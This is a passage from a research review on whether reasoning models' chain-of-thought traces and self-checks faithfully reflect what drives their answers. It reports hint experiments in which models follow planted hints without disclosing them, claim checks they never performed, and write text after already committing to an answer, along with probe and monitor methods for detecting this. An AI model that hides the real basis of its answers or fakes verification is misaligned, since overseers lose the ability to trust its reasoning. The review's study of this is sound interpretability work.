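Most of the evidence on omission comes from experiments that need no access to a model's internals. The experimenter asks a question twice, once plainly and once with something added that favors a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the addition probably caused the switch, and the experimenter can check whether the trace mentions the addition.

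Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct choice was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

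Those models wrote traces only when prompted to. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise with two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that hints swayed the models' answers but were frequently missing from their reasoning. The researchers used six kinds of hint, with questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a lack of room does not by itself explain the omissions.

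*Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from the same two sources. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, which left 10,276 cases for the five kinds of hint that consist of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted how often it acknowledged the hint.

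The study also used a second scoring method, in which a program searched the traces for telltale words, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any match as disclosure. A panel of three other models judged the traces that had no match. The table compares the two methods.

| Kind of hint | What the model was told | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Disclosure, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
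| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

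A written check can hide a hint's influence by presenting the hint as something to be checked. In the professor case, nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge found that only about half presented the answer as depending on the professor's opinion. The cosine trace similarly mentions the user's calculation in its last line, but as something the model verified, not as the source of the 0.8. A word search would still count that trace as disclosing the hint.

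The consistency hint, which told the model that it had already given the answer, had the lowest rate under the stricter judge. Of the six hints, it is the closest to a self-check, in which the model also sees its own earlier answer. In the experiment, though, the earlier answer was invented and came without any working.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. R1 disclosed hints 74.8% of the time in *Lie to Me* but 39% in Chen's study. *Lie to Me* attributes the difference to its more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. It also found no consistent relationship between a model's trace length and its disclosure rate. Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also matter. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of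 helpful ones. If this holds more widely, when a model relies on a correct suggestion, its trace will seldom mention it and will look like independent confirmation.

Models trained to reason at length seem to disclose more than those that aren't. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they were significantly better at describing the cues that had influenced them. It is hard to say whether the newest models have improved further. Some of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside its models, describe hint tests as no longer informative because recent Claude models rarely use the hints. Those models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw traces, so outsiders can't easily settle the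 matter.

A summary or final answer can omit much of what the trace contains. By a rough keyword count, models in *Lie to Me* acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their traces but only about 28.6% of their answers to the user. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93% of traces and none of its answers. *Lie to Me* interprets this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment, but final answers are usually short and omit most of the reasoning anyway.

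### Without planted hints

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might reason more openly when nobody is trying to mislead it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this with pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They gave 4,834 pairs to 15 models from six developers, asking each question ten times.

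In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no, with the written reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it again answered no, this time with the reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. A reader might accept either argument alone and would see the problem only after reading both.

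Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned toward yes or toward no on that type of question, and its errors went in the direction of that lean. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Allowing Claude a much longer trace made it slightly less faithful, because it invented reasons for a yes or a no where, under the shorter limit, it had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information.

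A model might also contradict itself because the two wordings lead it to recall different facts. That could explain pairs in which it gives a film two different release dates, but not the pairs in which it cites the same facts both times and argues from them differently, which made up 18% of the unfaithful pairs for the median model.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked at problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and one of their examples contains a written check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It noted that $n = 1$ works, tried a single set of numbers for $n = 2$ that didn't, and then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it found no solutions for any $n$ of 2 or more. The trace contains no such examination. The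 final answer, $n = 1$, is correct, but a reader who trusted the check would believe that the model had ruled out infinitely many cases, when it had tried one set of numbers for one case. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it judged the deduction obviously invalid, so it could recognize the gap when asked about it, though it hadn't done so while writing the solution.

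A model can also correct an error without writing out a check. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Counting phrases like "let me verify" will therefore miss some corrections, as well as include some checks that never took place.

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation of what a model did. They found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chain-of-thought treated it as a way of interpreting models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. One of their requirements for a good explanation also applies to written checks. If you can replace a statement with its opposite and still get the same answer, the statement did not support the answer, and experiments that edit the trace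 test for this.

The description of traces as frequently unfaithful fits the hint studies better than it fits ordinary questions. Arcuschin and colleagues found that most reasoning on those questions was faithful. They recommend using traces to discount bad answers, not to certify good ones. A visible mistake in a trace or a problem reported by a self-check is a reason for doubt, but a trace or self-check that shows no problem may omit whatever decided the answer.

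### When a model needs its trace

Hint studies may make traces look worse than they are, because using a hint takes no reasoning. A model that reads "the answer is C" can repeat it, as *Reasoning for No Reason* points out, so the hint can determine the answer without appearing in the trace. Emmons and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both found traces more informative when the model needed them to do the task.

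A model has to write out a calculation that is too long to do internally. Suppose a hint gave the answer only as the remainder after dividing one long number by another. A model that couldn't do the division internally would have to write it out, and a reader would see where the answer came from. The model could still hide the calculation in a private code, but it would have to develop one first.

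The argument gives less reason to trust self-checks than to trust reasoning in general. When a confirmatory check begins, the result is already in the text, so the model can repeat it without recomputing it, as it could with the 408 in the cinema example. But in a corrective check, the right number isn't there to copy, so the model has to get it another way. If the correction takes several steps of arithmetic, the model probably has to write them down.

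A hard problem doesn't always make a check necessary, either. Most of the difficulty in the Putnam problem is in proving that no larger $n$ works, but a model that only has to give the final answer, "$n = 1$", can guess it from a few small cases. The examination the model claimed to have made would have been necessary only if someone had asked for the proof.

### What hint studies leave out

A hint study measures whether a model discloses an influence, which doesn't establish whether the model checked its work. A model that admitted taking the professor's answer would score as faithful even if it failed to check that answer. If another model started from the professor's answer, tested it properly and found that it held, it would still score as unfaithful for not admitting where it started.

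The scoring also excludes checks that worked. Suppose a model tests the professor's answer, finds it wrong and keeps its own. Its answer hasn't changed, so *Lie to Me* leaves the case out of the disclosure rate. The case is counted among the roughly two-thirds of runs in which a text hint didn't produce a switch, along with runs in which the model ignored the hint or had already chosen the hinted answer.

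Researchers could still learn something about detection from the remaining cases. The hints always pointed to wrong answers, so apart from a few questions where the answer key is wrong, every scored trace ends in an error. Any self-check in those traces that approved the final answer therefore missed an error. *Lie to Me* has released its traces, so researchers could count these checks and compare them with the checks the same models wrote when they answered correctly without a hint. To estimate a detection rate, they would also need the runs in which a check caught the bad hint, separated from those in which the model never considered the hint.

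## How often do self-checks change the answer?

Researchers have studied ordinary checking by counting how often a model's answer changes after a check in traces written without hints or planted errors. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 traces from each model. The easiest set is Math500, on which the best models score above 95%. The hardest are AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, from a contest for strong American high school students.

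### Counting the answers in a trace

A long trace usually states an answer several times before it ends. To find these answers, Kang and colleagues gave another language model the problem and the trace, and asked for every line that stated an answer or came within a trivial step of one. This model didn't have to solve the problem or judge the answers. Human reviewers approved about 94% of the 426 extracted answers they checked. A program then marked each answer right or wrong.

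Kang and colleagues call the text between one answer and the next a reflection. They sort reflections into five types by what happens to the answer.

| Answer before | Answer after | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Jiang (2026) goes further in *FoE*, arguing that a model's first solution is its best.

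A reflection in this sense can be a careful second solution or just a line or two before the model repeats its answer. The count therefore includes text that isn't presented as a check, which raises the confirmatory share.

### A small gain can be a large share of the errors

The 90% figure is hard to interpret without an error rate. The good check from the earlier table, which flags 80% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, would confirm 90% of answers if about 11% of them were wrong. But if it also replaced every error it caught with the right answer, fewer than 2.5% of answers would have to be wrong for fewer than 2% of checks to be corrective. Averaged over the five sets, the models' first answers were wrong between 11% and 39% of the time.

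This count understates how useful the checks are, because models keep checking after they have fixed a mistake. Suppose one trace in ten starts with a wrong answer, every trace contains four reflections, and the first reflection always fixes the mistake. Only 2.5% of the reflections would be corrective, even though no trace would end with a wrong answer.

Comparing each trace's first answer with its final one avoids this problem. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for four of the eight models, calculated from the accuracies Kang and colleagues report.

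| Model | Math500, first answer | Math500, final answer | AIME 2024, first answer | AIME 2024, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4.8% | 1.6% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 2.6% | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.1% | 6.1% | 23.6% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.8% | 9.2% | 46.7% | 47.9% |

On Math500, the text after the first answer removed between 29% and 67% of the errors, depending on the model. On AIME 2024 it removed at most 9%, and one model's accuracy fell slightly. Averaged over all five sets, the reduction was between 7% and 19%. For a model that already gets 95% of answers right, a gain of three points removes most of the remaining errors.

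Some of the improvement on Math500 may come from extraction errors. If the extractor treated a half-finished result as an answer, the finished result would look like a correction, and about 6% of extracted answers were faulty in some way. But Kang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B with a small detector that ended the reasoning at the first answer. The model's error rate on Math500 rose from 2.6% to 5.6%, so the later text does seem to prevent about half the errors there. Across the five sets, stopping early lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and reduced token use by 30%.

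Taken together, the checks on Math500 are therefore not ceremonial. Those on AIME are closer to ceremonial, although a check that finds an error but leads to another wrong answer counts as no help in this comparison.

### Do easier problems draw more checking?

Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times in an average Math500 trace, but only about four times on the harder AIME problems. Six of the eight models followed this pattern, and Kang and colleagues conclude that models match their checking poorly to the difficulty of the problem. However, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models reflect more often as problems get harder, and *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) finds that they also use human-like turns of phrase more often. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* counted an average of 414 reflections per AIME problem for one model and 838 for another, so some of those traces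 probably got stuck in repetition.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers measure the total length of the checking or its share of the trace. All eight models Kang tested wrote more text after the first answer on AIME 2024, the harder benchmark, than on Math500. Qwen3-8B averaged 3,676 tokens after the first answer on AIME and 2,345 on Math500. But its AIME traces were about three times as long, so the later text made up a smaller share of them.

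Checking removed the most errors on easy problems, so heavy checking there isn't obviously a mistake either. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gives a better reason to doubt that models check where they need to. Models continued their traces for about as long after a first step that already gave the right answer as after one that didn't, and a wrong first step usually led to a wrong final answer.

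### Training on traces with more checks

Models trained on long traces full of checks do better than models trained on shorter ones, which is odd if most of the checks change nothing. To find out why, Kang and colleagues varied how much checking the training traces contained. They took traces that stated the correct answer more than six times and cut each one after its first answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written the trace then wrote a final answer from that point. This produced six training sets, each trimmed to 28 million tokens. They used these sets to train two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

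With traces written by Qwen3-8B, training on traces with six answers instead of one raised accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later changes for 0.3, even though the models now wrote about 5,600 more tokens after the first answer. With traces written by DeepSeek-R1, later changes accounted for 1.15 of the 3.8 points gained. The one-answer set covered twice as many problems, so the advantage didn't come from seeing more of them. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer traces show the model several ways to solve the same problem. The trained models took about as long as before to reach their first answer, which is evidence against the idea that they had learned to check more before giving it.

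Those traces had mostly reached the right answer early, so they may have offered few corrections to learn from. In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that contained a correction from none to all. Whatever the share, a wrong answer after training had a 4% to 6% chance of being followed by a right one at the next attempt. Reinforcement learning also helped mainly by improving the first answer. In two models, it raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and the gain from later changes by 0.3 and 0.1 points.

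### Rechecking intermediate results

Kang's count begins at the first complete answer, but a model can check its work before that. In the cinema example, it might have verified the 408 before subtracting the broken seats. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied such intermediate checks in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They used GPT-5 to identify the steps in traces from four models where the model commented on its own reasoning, often about a third of all steps. GPT-5 then sorted these into rethinking, where the model tries another approach, and rechecking, where it verifies something it has already worked out. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

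If checks caught 80% of errors, these figures would imply that about 6% to 19% of the intermediate results were wrong, which is believable for contest mathematics. The figures would fit equally well if the checks caught fewer errors and more of the results were wrong. Long and colleagues describe most of the rechecks as redundant, but they instructed GPT-5 to classify a check that misses a real error the same way as one that confirms a correct result.

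GPT-5 can also misjudge what a step is doing. A human expert who labeled 1,000 of the same steps agreed with it on 88.7% and found 54 corrections among 482 rechecks, or about 11%. However, GPT-5 had already picked out these steps as reflective, so the comparison doesn't test that first selection. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, give some reason to worry about that selection. They had people label the sentences in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to school-level problems, and then tried several automatic methods. The best, using the older model GPT-4.1, matched the human labels about 80% of the time. It often mistook analysis or calculation for verification, and people had given a different label to about a third of the sentences it labeled as verification. Such mistakes inflate the confirmatory count, because an ordinary calculation seldom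 overturns an earlier result.

Long and colleagues blocked the rechecks to see whether they were needed. When a small classifier detected a sentence that began a recheck, the system inserted a line stating that the result needed no further checking and that the model should go on to the next step. A plain "No need to check" worked less well, because the model sometimes wrote that it would check anyway, and did so repeatedly.

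Blocking every recheck shortened the traces by 11% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. That is 7% to 10% more wrong answers, so some of the rechecks had been useful. A more selective version searched 10,000 earlier checks for the 30 most similar to each new one, and blocked the new check only if more than 80% of those 30 had corrected nothing. This shortened the traces by 8% to 9%. Accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

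Models therefore seem not to need many of their rechecks. But blocking a check leaves accuracy unchanged whether the check would have confirmed a right result or missed a wrong one, so this experiment can't distinguish redundant checks from ceremonial ones.

### Corrections on the way to the first answer

The strongest evidence that checks can help comes from *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). They used language models to split 1,260 traces into short steps and label how each step related to earlier ones, for instance by drawing a conclusion from them, starting to verify them or contradicting them. The traces came from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones working on AIME problems, graduate-level science questions and debating topics. On average, each trace contained 19.1 checks in the middle of a solution, which Lee and colleagues call local verification, and 6.1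 checks on a whole answer.

When a local check ended in an explicit correction, a judge model rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements as correct. It found that 20% of the replacements contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the original steps. These figures cover only checks that corrected something, so they don't measure how many errors the other checks missed. Because 64% and 84% add up to 148%, the judge must have accepted both versions in at least 48% of cases, perhaps because some corrections only refine a step that was already sound.

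These results are compatible with Kang's. Comparing first and final answers misses the gain from any slip the model fixes before its first answer, so the benefit of checking could be larger than the measured 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues also compared models' remarks about their own steps with whether those steps were correct, which comes close to a test of sensitivity. On the mathematics and science questions, 78.1% of steps that received an approving remark were correct, compared with 66.2% for uncertain remarks and 45.6% for negative ones. Approval is therefore some evidence that a step is correct, although more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong. Most wrong steps did no harm, because about 80% of them were in lines of reasoning that the final answer didn't depend on.

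### Changes for the worse

A check can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) looked for this by forcing models that reason about images to answer after every step. On 4% to 23% of questions, depending on the model and the question set, the model would have answered correctly at some earlier point but ended up wrong. Lucky guesses by models that waver between options inflate these figures. But the rate was higher for open questions (24%) than for multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses should be more common.

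d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched more than a million traces, mostly from one small model, for places where the model dropped its approach for a different one. They found such shifts in about 6% of traces. On mathematics problems, the small model was right in 14% of traces with a shift and 33% of those without. Models may simply change course more on problems they find hard, and comparing traces on the same problem reduces the gap from 18 points to about 8.

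The same study also had the small model answer each problem again after a message saying that it needed to reconsider. Its accuracy on Math500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Out of 320,000 attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right (23% of the wrong answers) and 23,500 went from right to wrong (23% of the right answers). Accuracy rose only because two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started with mostly right answers would have become less accurate.

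Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested eleven recent models on rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. The models corrected between 3% and 23% of their wrong initial answers and abandoned between 0% and 11% of their right ones. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% and abandoned 5.9%, while MiniMax M3 corrected 3.9% and abandoned 11.1%. The figures for some commercial models are less informative because their visible reasoning was so short. GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 100 characters per puzzle, so most of its checking may have been hidden.

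In 33% to 67% of traces where a model pointed out a conflict between its answer and the clues, it made no effective revision afterward. Guo and colleagues then restarted two Qwen models from a point where they had a wrong answer and had noticed a conflict. The models kept the wrong answer 57% and 48% of the time when given their earlier reasoning, but 25% and 9% of the time when given only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence and the conflict. The earlier reasoning had apparently made them more likely to keep the wrong answer. Removing it raised the rate of right answers only slightly, from 10% to 18% for one model and from 11% to 16% for the other.

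## Has the model settled on its answer before it checks?

A check may leave the answer unchanged because the model had already settled on it, as the puzzle experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests. Several research groups have tried to measure how early models settle on their answers.

### Three ways to date commitment

Boppana and colleagues applied three methods to the same traces from two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU that mostly tests factual recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult 198-question subset of GPQA.

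To force an answer, the researchers cut the trace after some step by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker, started the answer for the model, and recorded the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D. However, the model would not have stopped there on its own, and small models seem to handle the interruption badly. Scalena and colleagues add that forcing an answer may make a model commit to one when it would otherwise have kept reasoning.

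The second method is an attention probe, which reads the model's activations for all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one. Boppana and colleagues trained it on traces cut at random points to predict the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU traces, the best probe picked the final answer 88% of the time. A simpler probe that used one token at a time picked it 32% of the time, where guessing would give about 25%. Information about the answer is therefore present early but spread over many tokens, and the probe might be combining pieces that the model hasn't yet combined. Forced answering makes this less likely, because it requires the model to combine them itself. Near the start of R1's MMLU traces, forced answering was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed.

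For the third method, a second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace up to the same point and predicted which option the first model would choose. It was told not to solve the question itself, and to make a prediction only if the text leaned toward an option. Its predictions therefore measure how much the text has revealed. A reader who knew the subject might guess the answer sooner.

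### How far the text lags behind

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were often right from the first step, while the monitor took much of the trace to catch up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize the difference in a performativity rate. They plot each method's accuracy against the position in the trace, smooth the curves, and compare their slopes in every twentieth of the trace:

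$$\text{rate} = \left|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\right|,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average slope of a curve. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over a trace and the monitor's rises from 45% to 95%. Counting the whole trace as one unit of length, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, and the rate is 0.40. A rate near zero means that the text discloses the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it.

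| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate measures how quickly the gap closes, not how large it is. If the monitor stayed 40 points behind the probe throughout, the rate would be zero. The conclusion doesn't depend on the rate, because the accuracy curves also show a smaller gap on the harder questions. But the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond is much sharper for R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU.

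These averages also don't show how many traces were settled from the start, so Boppana and colleagues counted the MMLU traces in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. They found 215 of R1's 522 traces (41%) and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 (24%). Even on easy questions, then, the probability was below 90% at some point in most traces.

Smaller models find the same questions harder, and probes can read their answers only later in the trace. On MMLU, a probe could read the answer of the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, almost at once. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version trained to imitate the full model's output, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Three sizes in between hardly differed from one another, and the probes for two of them were unreliable, so the trend rests mostly on the largest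 and smallest models.

### Stopping at the first sign of confidence

If a probe can read the answer early, a system could stop the model there and use the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues say this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. At a fixed threshold of 95% confidence, they report token savings of 68% on MMLU and 33% on GPQA-Diamond for R1, and 61% and 26% for GPT-OSS.

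On MMLU, R1 kept 96.7% of its original accuracy and GPT-OSS kept 94.9%. A model that normally got 90% of questions right would drop to 87% if it kept 96.7% of its accuracy, so it would make 30% more mistakes. Some of the accuracy that R1 and GPT-OSS lost is probably due to the probe, since the system takes its answer from the probe and not from the model. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 skipped a third of its tokens without losing accuracy, so its traces on hard questions also contained text that didn't improve the answers.

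### When the model changes course

Boppana and colleagues also have evidence that expressions of doubt can be genuine. They had Gemini mark each step in which the model backtracked, had a sudden realization, or reconsidered what it had written. They report that these steps appear almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in internal confidence, and conclude that the steps reflect real uncertainty. If models wrote "wait" purely out of habit, such steps should be just as common in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout.

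The counts support a weaker version of this claim. In R1's MMLU traces, the model changed course 2.0 times per hundred steps when the probe was sure throughout and 4.5 times otherwise. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. Each kind of change was rarer in the confident traces, in both models. So these steps carry information about the model's internal state, but a roughly twofold difference is far too small to say that they occur "almost exclusively" in the less confident traces.

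This evidence mainly covers corrective checks. Gemini was instructed to mark only genuine changes of course, so it would probably have skipped a check that ended in "Yes, that checks out". Most self-checks are confirmatory like that one.

If a written change of course reflected a change inside the model, the two should also happen close together. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading option between neighboring steps, then searched the next ten steps for written reconsideration. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond, this pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. The results also varied considerably with the number of steps searched and the size of the shift. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure at some point in the trace, but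 not that it was changing its mind at that moment.

Two of R1's traces contain similar reasoning text, but the model's confidence changed in only one of them. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave its eventual answer a probability of over 90% before it had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, with no change in its confidence. Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The model leaned toward option B, which is correct for Python 2, and its confidence in B reached 90% as it went through the options. At step 38 it noted a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved to the right answer. A system that stopped the model at 90% confidence would have kept the wrong answer.

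### Where the answer stops changing

Scalena and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence in traces from three open models to find the commitment boundary, the point where confidence rises most. The rise is usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for Math500 problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%.

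Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the model family than on difficulty. This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' result, despite the apparent contradiction, because Scalena and colleagues discarded every trace for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. A model is most likely to be settled from the start on those questions.

Before the boundary, models often tried out other answers. Scalena and colleagues call an answer a mid-guess if the model would have given it with some confidence at that point but later dropped it. On Math500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Self-checks before the boundary may have helped replace some of these guesses, but Scalena and colleagues don't count how many.

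After the boundary, gpt-oss-20b still wrote a lot of hedging and rechecking, but no trace lost half or more of the confidence it had gained from reasoning. This is partly a result of the method, because a late check that overturned an earlier answer would normally have moved the boundary to that check or later.

To test whether the later text could still affect the answer, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems by up to five in either direction. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they altered half, it stayed the same in 72%. They also cut traces off at the boundary and altered numbers in the part before it. The answer then stayed the same in only 61% of runs with 20% of the numbers altered, and 27% with half altered. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because cutting the trace also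 removed any later text from which the model could have recovered the answer. The earlier text clearly matters more, but the later text still has some effect, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

### Are the later steps real verification?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, arguing that much of what models write after committing to an answer isn't genuine verification. They tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems using the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at a given layer into probabilities for the next token. At the end of each reasoning step, they measured the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps,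 averaged over models and problem sets.

Only some of the other 38.1% of steps are cases of early commitment, because either measure can register the answer first. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the answer tended to appear in the text before the internal measure registered it. A model can also score high on agreement without ever reaching the correct answer, because the two measures agree at every step if it never considers or writes that answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 78% for agreement on GPQA-Diamond, yet in another part of the study it got none of 40 GPQA-Diamond questions right before an extra round of checking.

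Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. They labeled 58.0% of them "confabulated steps", which they describe as text written after the answer had stabilized. The definition in their appendix is broader because it doesn't require the model to have committed to an answer first. A step counts as confabulated if the internal measure and the text disagree and the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. A step during which the probability stayed at 1% would qualify, provided the correct answer had already appeared in the text.

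Li and colleagues also estimate that 85.4% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the model had not settled on the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. They present this as evidence that confabulation is more than a side effect of early commitment. But it also makes the 58.0% figure a poor estimate of how much text comes after commitment.

Li and colleagues base their argument about verification on 314 traces containing 1,704 confabulated steps. The committed answer never changed during any of these steps. They reason that if the model had really been verifying, at least a few of the checks would have led to a revision.

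However, these steps were selected because they barely moved the probability of the correct answer. Each trace contained about 5.4 of them on average, so if each moved the probability by less than 0.02, together they could shift it by no more than about 0.11. The average probability was 0.85, so these steps could hardly have changed the answer in a typical trace. A check that caught and fixed an error would have moved the probability much further, so the selection would have excluded it.

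An average of 0.85 for the correct answer also means the models mostly had nothing to correct, so a careful check would have looked the same as an empty one.

### Replacing the text and cutting it short

Li and colleagues also edited the traces. In one experiment, they took 1,733 traces that had confabulated steps but no other type of mismatch above a set level. In each trace, they replaced one confabulated step with one of the same length from another trace, left the rest unchanged, and made the model answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby or random step instead lowered it by about 2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the model ignores the content of confabulated steps.

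This is better evidence than the unchanged answers, because the models could have reacted to the replacement and on average didn't. But the difference is small, and replacing almost any single step did little harm. The average also combines opposite effects. The replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, and raised it by 9.7 points on a task about tracking objects as they change places. Even if the replacement had no effect on any task, that wouldn't distinguish redundant checks from ceremonial ones. Blocking rechecks didn't distinguish them for Long and colleagues either.

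In another experiment, Li and colleagues cut traces short at a confabulated step and made the model answer from there. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random step, which they take as confirmation that confabulated steps don't contribute to the answer. But they always chose the confabulated step where the probability of the correct answer was highest, so a random cut was likely to do worse. The advantage over cutting one or two steps away was 2.8 points. It was about 8 points on two sets of puzzles with simple answers, and close to zero on Math500 and GPQA-Diamond. They suggest that on problems needing heavy computation, the cut removes some of the computation the model needs.

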